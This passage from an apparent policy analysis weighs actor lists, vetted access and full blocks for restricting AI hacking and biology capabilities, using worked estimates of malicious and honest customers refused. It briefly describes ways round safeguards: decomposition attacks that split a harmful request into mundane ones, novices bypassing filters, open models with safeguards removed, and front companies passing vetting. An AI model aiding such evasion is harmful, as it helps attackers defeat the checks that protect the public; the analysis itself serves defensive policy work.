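| Flagged honest customers whom reviewers then refuse | 1 in 100, about 100 | Screening: no direct measurement |
| Customers who want the hacking abilities | 50,000, including all 100 malicious ones | Customer checks: OpenAI's approved pool |
| Vetting errors | 10% or 30%, for honest and malicious applicants alike | Customer checks: no published rate |
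| Malicious customers who manage without the blocked abilities | None, to begin with | Failing thresholds: bypasses and open models |

The number of malicious customers is the weakest input. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic 2026), but that total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available. About 52,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or 3 percent. The reversal rate isn't the rate of mistaken bans, because most banned users never appealed and some may have had good reason not to.

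The detection rate is better supported by evidence. AML Analytics (2025), a company that sells tests of screening software, examined 30 financial firms for South Africa's central bank in 2014. The firms' systems scored an average of 83 percent for unaltered names and 70 percent for altered ones. By 2017 the scores were 93 and 89 percent. If the detection rate is between 70 and 93 percent, the list stops between 7 and a little over 9 malicious customers.

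### The three rules compared

With only a list, the developer can look for the 10 malicious customers who use a listed name, and at 90 percent detection it stops 9 of them. The other 91 get full access. If the developer also knew who owned every customer, it could look for 20 and would stop 18. The Entity List doesn't currently provide that gain because BIS has suspended its ownership rule, though a company may apply a stricter policy of its own. Owners would also be hard to identify. The FCA found that some British financial firms struggled to work out who ultimately owned a customer or to interpret complicated forms of control.

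A full block stops all 100, but also the 49,900 honest customers who wanted the hacking abilities for their work. Anthropic's restricted programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, gives some idea of what they would lose. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October. Defenders would have found some of these with other tools, but they would have missed the rest under a block without exceptions.

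With vetted access, the developer examines 50,000 applicants and can ignore the other 950,000 customers. If it misjudges 10 percent of honest applicants and 10 percent of malicious ones, it refuses 4,990 honest people and approves 10 malicious ones.

| Rule | Malicious customers stopped | Malicious customers with access | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| List with perfect ownership data | 18 | 82 | 100 |
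| Full block | 100 | 0 | 49,900 |
| Vetted access, 10% errors | 90 | 10 | 4,990 |
| Vetted access, 30% errors | 70 | 30 | 14,970 |

A customer refused because of a list match may lose the whole service, while an applicant refused vetted access keeps the ordinary model.

No rule both stops the most malicious customers and refuses the fewest honest ones, so the choice depends on how many honest customers a developer is willing to refuse to stop one more malicious one. Moving from a list to vetted access with a 10 percent error rate stops 81 more malicious customers and refuses 4,890 more honest ones, or about 60 for each malicious customer stopped. Moving from vetted access to a full block stops the last 10 malicious customers and refuses another 44,910 honest ones, or about 4,500 for each.

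Refusing 60 people access to hacking tools looks justified. The extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 may have hit 17 organisations in a month, and the people refused could still use the ordinary model and apply again. Refusing 4,500 people is much harder to justify for hacking, since many of them would be defending others against attacks. It could still be right for detailed help with a deadly virus, where one success might kill far more than 4,500 people.

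### Which inputs change the ranking

The table below varies one input at a time, with vetting errors at 10 percent unless stated otherwise. It shows how many extra honest customers are refused for each extra malicious customer stopped.

| Change | Price of moving from a list to vetted access | Price of moving from vetted access to a full block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 4,491 |
| More lone actors: only 2 malicious customers listed or owned, 1 under the listed name | 55 | 4,491 |
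| Perfect ownership data | 68 | 4,491 |
| Half the malicious customers bypass the safeguards | 136 | 8,982 |
| 90% of malicious customers can use another model instead | 604 | 44,910 |
| Vetting errors of 30% | 244 | 1,164 |
| 5,000 applicants instead of 50,000 | 5 | 441 |

Lone actors and ownership data barely affect the comparison, because the list stops few people either way. With perfect ownership data, it stops 18 malicious customers, twice as many as before but only a fifth as many as vetting stops. At 90 percent detection, a list would match vetted access only if all 100 malicious customers were listed or owned by listed parties, and the developer knew all the owners.

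The result changes if the developer only checks passports, traces owners and compares the names with a list, because an unlisted criminal with a genuine passport would get through. With perfect ownership data, this vetting stops 18 malicious customers, the same as a list with the same data, but it still turns away 4,990 honest applicants whose documents fail. If there were also more lone actors, so that only 2 malicious customers were on the list or owned by someone on it, the vetting would stop about 2. A developer that cared enough about stopping those 2 to accept turning away the honest applicants would do better to block everyone.

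Vetting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it about unlisted people, such as whether they do security work. If vetting costs little enough, vetted access is the best choice until vetting's error rate reaches about 48 percent, which is nearly as bad as tossing a coin.

Even the easy part of the job, checking identity documents, may be unreliable. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven remote document-checking systems, run for the US Department of Homeland Security. One system met the target for rejecting forgeries and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, but none met both.

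**A leaky threshold** is the change that most clearly reverses the ranking, but the effect depends on how the leak happens. If malicious customers bypass the safeguards on the developer's own model, full blocks and vetted access both stop fewer of them. A list is unaffected, because a customer the developer has turned away has no account to use. When nine in ten can bypass the safeguards, vetted access stops 9 malicious customers, the same number as a list, and refuses 4,890 more honest ones. The evidence on how often people can bypass safeguards is mixed. Most novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues had little trouble getting past them, but Anthropic's newer classifier blocks one known method almost entirely.

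Malicious customers who don't need the restricted abilities have the same effect on the arithmetic. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice who made some glaring mistakes breached 14 companies while AI agents did the work. If half of the 100 malicious customers can do their damage with ordinary tools, vetted access affects only the other half and stops 45. Also screening all customers against the list would catch 4 or 5 of the 50 who never apply for vetted access.

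If malicious customers can switch to another company's model or an open one, every rule prevents less harm by the same proportion. When 90 percent of them can switch, a list prevents the harm of about 1 customer, vetted access 9 and a full block 10. The rules keep the same order, but each refuses ten times as many honest customers for every malicious one it stops, since the number of honest customers refused doesn't change. A developer willing to refuse 500 honest customers to stop one malicious one would choose vetted access if no one could switch, but a list once about 88 percent of malicious customers could. At that point the restriction does little good, and the developer should probably drop it.

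Honest customers can switch too, though less freely than criminals, and this lowers the cost of refusing them.

**The number of applicants** is the input the developer controls most. The assumption of 50,000, or 5 percent of customers, is probably too high. According to OpenAI, it had thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September 2026. Its customer base was many times larger. With 5,000 applicants, of whom 100 are malicious, the burden of moving from a list to vetted access drops to 5 refusals. A full block also deprives fewer people of access.

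The figure depends on how accurately the safeguards pick out dangerous work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models are conservative and block most security work, while the company tries to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they stop. Every programmer whose ordinary work triggers the safeguards becomes a possible applicant.

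*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests checking identity only for requests in a grey zone, where the right answer depends on who is asking and why. For example, a question about a virus's surface proteins could come from a student or from someone who wants the virus to evade the immune system. *Asymmetry by Design* makes a similar proposal for hacking. A classifier would flag requests that have both good and bad uses, and the model would answer them only for authorised users. The paper adds that other companies that run the model for customers may need the same tools.

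A grey-zone check would also deal with decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a clearly harmful question into mundane ones that a filter lets through. If each mundane question falls in the grey zone, the attacker has to give a name before asking any of them. But the developer would need to draw the zone widely to catch these questions, which would bring back up the number of honest people it has to check.

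### Two things the example leaves out

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets the company's rules for vetted security access, lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If each attempt is independent and every refused applicant tries once more, the number of honest people refused falls from 4,990 to 499, while the number of malicious ones approved rises from 10 to 19. That is a good exchange for the developer, but if the malicious applicants made ten attempts each, 65 of the 100 would be approved, and they are likely to be more persistent than honest ones. In practice attempts aren't independent, because a refugee without a passport will fail each time and a developer can look harder at someone applying for the tenth time.

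The example also counts malicious customers as if each did equal harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates harm from hacking by multiplying four things:

extra harm = extra attempts as a share of normal × normal number of attempts × success rate × harm per success

The paper estimates the extra harm separately for attackers of different skill. It assumes that a model at the level of Mythos Preview gives little help to state operations, which depend on patience, stealth and rare access to the target. Most newcomers that AI draws into attacks on such difficult targets fail. The paper puts the extra harm at about $56 billion for a model at the level of GPT-5.5, but that total depends heavily on the assumed number of ordinary attacks.

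The paper also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many attackers there are. This matters for vetting because the malicious applicants who pass are likely to be the more careful ones. If each of the 10 who pass would do five times as much harm as each of the 90 who don't, about 36 percent of the potential harm gets through instead of 10 percent. A developer would need to keep watching approved customers closely even if its approvals were nearly always right.

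### Refusing named parties or admitting approved ones

A list of parties to refuse and a list of parties to admit can give the same results on the day a developer writes them, but different results later. CodePath, which teaches programming, gives the example of a programmer who wants to allow options A, B and C and forbid D, E and F, and can do so by listing either three. If a dangerous option Z appears later, a list of forbidden options lets it through until somebody adds it, while a list of allowed options blocks it even if nobody knows about it. In the developer's case, Z is any of the 80 malicious customers with no connection to a listed party.

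Honest people whom the developer wrongly refuses have every reason to complain, so it can learn from them and correct its checks, but criminals who benefit from a gap in an actor list won't report it. A developer that admits only approved customers still makes errors that nobody reports, but it has a file on each person it approved by mistake, which should help it find out afterwards what went wrong.

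IEEE, the engineering society, considers a list of refused parties appropriate when there are too many legitimate users to name and the known bad ones are fewer and change less often. Its example is email, because no provider can list every honest sender. A list of approved parties suits a small, predictable group, such as the programs allowed to run on an industrial control system. IEEE describes this approach, which refuses by default, as mathematically more secure in well-defined settings, but says it requires more administration and is less flexible.

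By that standard, a developer should use different lists above and below its capability threshold. A million people who want help with letters and homework are like email senders, while the few thousand who want to write attack code are more like the users of a control system, although that group changes more often. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* divides access along these lines but adds a middle tier for research and experimentation, where users register and the developer records what they do. Its top tier is for vetted organisations, so an independent researcher would be limited to the middle one.

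Newcomers bear most of the burden of approved lists. Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). By the time Anthropic announced some 150 more in June, existing partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The new partners had to meet a set of security criteria and had no access to the programme's model until then, and everyone outside the 200 still had none.

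Anthropic's current rules are more open and have three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and is open to individuals. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and writing attack code, and is open only to organisations. Its reviews were meant to take two weeks but were taking longer because of demand. The highest level is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review every application.

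A small testing firm without recognised credentials can still apply for Red Team Access if it has all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

These are reasonable questions, and a criminal would struggle to answer several of them. But a new firm founded by two excellent testers has to wait a year for access, and it needs a client before it can get the tools its competitors use to win clients.

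Suppose such a rule excludes 5,000 of the 49,900 honest applicants in the example because they are too new. The developer refuses all of them, plus 10 percent of the other 44,900, for a total of 9,490 honest refusals instead of 4,990. Even if the rule also stopped half of the 10 malicious applicants who would otherwise pass, it would refuse 900 more honest applicants for each one stopped, 15 times as many as the original vetting refuses for each one it stops. A criminal could also avoid the rule by buying an older company. It therefore makes more sense for access to the most dangerous abilities than for general security work. Anthropic softens it by giving applicants a lower level of access, if they qualify, while it considers them for a higher one.

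Approved lists are also spreading in the chip trade. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips fall under its strictest performance controls unless their designer is on a list of approved or authorised firms. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging companies can overcome that presumption. A factory can't rely on a start-up's own statement of how powerful its chip is, so an established designer has an easier time than a start-up with an identical chip.

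### A state laboratory and an unknown individual

A developer that relies only on an actor list has a 90 percent chance of stopping a foreign military laboratory on the Entity List if the laboratory applies under its own name. That chance falls almost to zero if the laboratory uses an unlisted subsidiary, a reseller or an employee's personal account.

To pass vetting, the laboratory needs a company with real documents, a plausible business, qualified staff and no visible connection to its owner. A state can supply all of this several times over. Ten front companies would probably get at least one account, just as ten attempts by one applicant would. The developer's best hope is that the fronts share something, such as a director or a payment card, so that catching one exposes the others.

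Some kinds of vetting would help a state laboratory gain access. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that access to AI tools for designing proteins and other biological material should depend on belonging to an institution. This is partly sensible, because most designs are useless until somebody tests them in a laboratory, which usually takes an institution, so the rule would bother few legitimate researchers. The paper also favours clear responsibility and penalties over automatic filters, which it argues would refuse too many harmless requests. But a state laboratory is also an institution, and its staff have colleagues who will vouch for them. A developer that grants access by institution therefore needs an actor list to identify which ones to exclude, and this is probably the best use of a list for hosted models.

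The laboratory also faces the headquarters test in the November 2026 rule when it rents chips. If its ultimate parent is in China, founding another subsidiary doesn't help unless the laboratory also hides the ownership or rents less than the limit.

An actor list does not stop an unknown individual. A rule requiring institutional affiliation would shut that person out immediately, along with every honest amateur.

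Under Anthropic's rules, the individual could apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the security work. Someone with a genuine passport and no history would pass the first two parts, so the decision depends on whether the description is convincing. If the individual is approved, the developer knows whom to report, which might deter an impulsive person more than a determined one. The individual would still need an organisation to get the attack-writing abilities at the next level.

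A full block stops the individual more reliably than it stops the laboratory, which may have programmers who can build their own tools or run an open model with its safeguards removed. If *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is right that states gain little from current models in hacking, a refusal also makes more difference to what the individual can do. But a threshold restricts only abilities above it. The novice who breached 14 companies needed only vague prompts. For someone like that, where the developer sets the threshold and how closely it monitors ordinary accounts matter more than how well it vets people who apply for more access.
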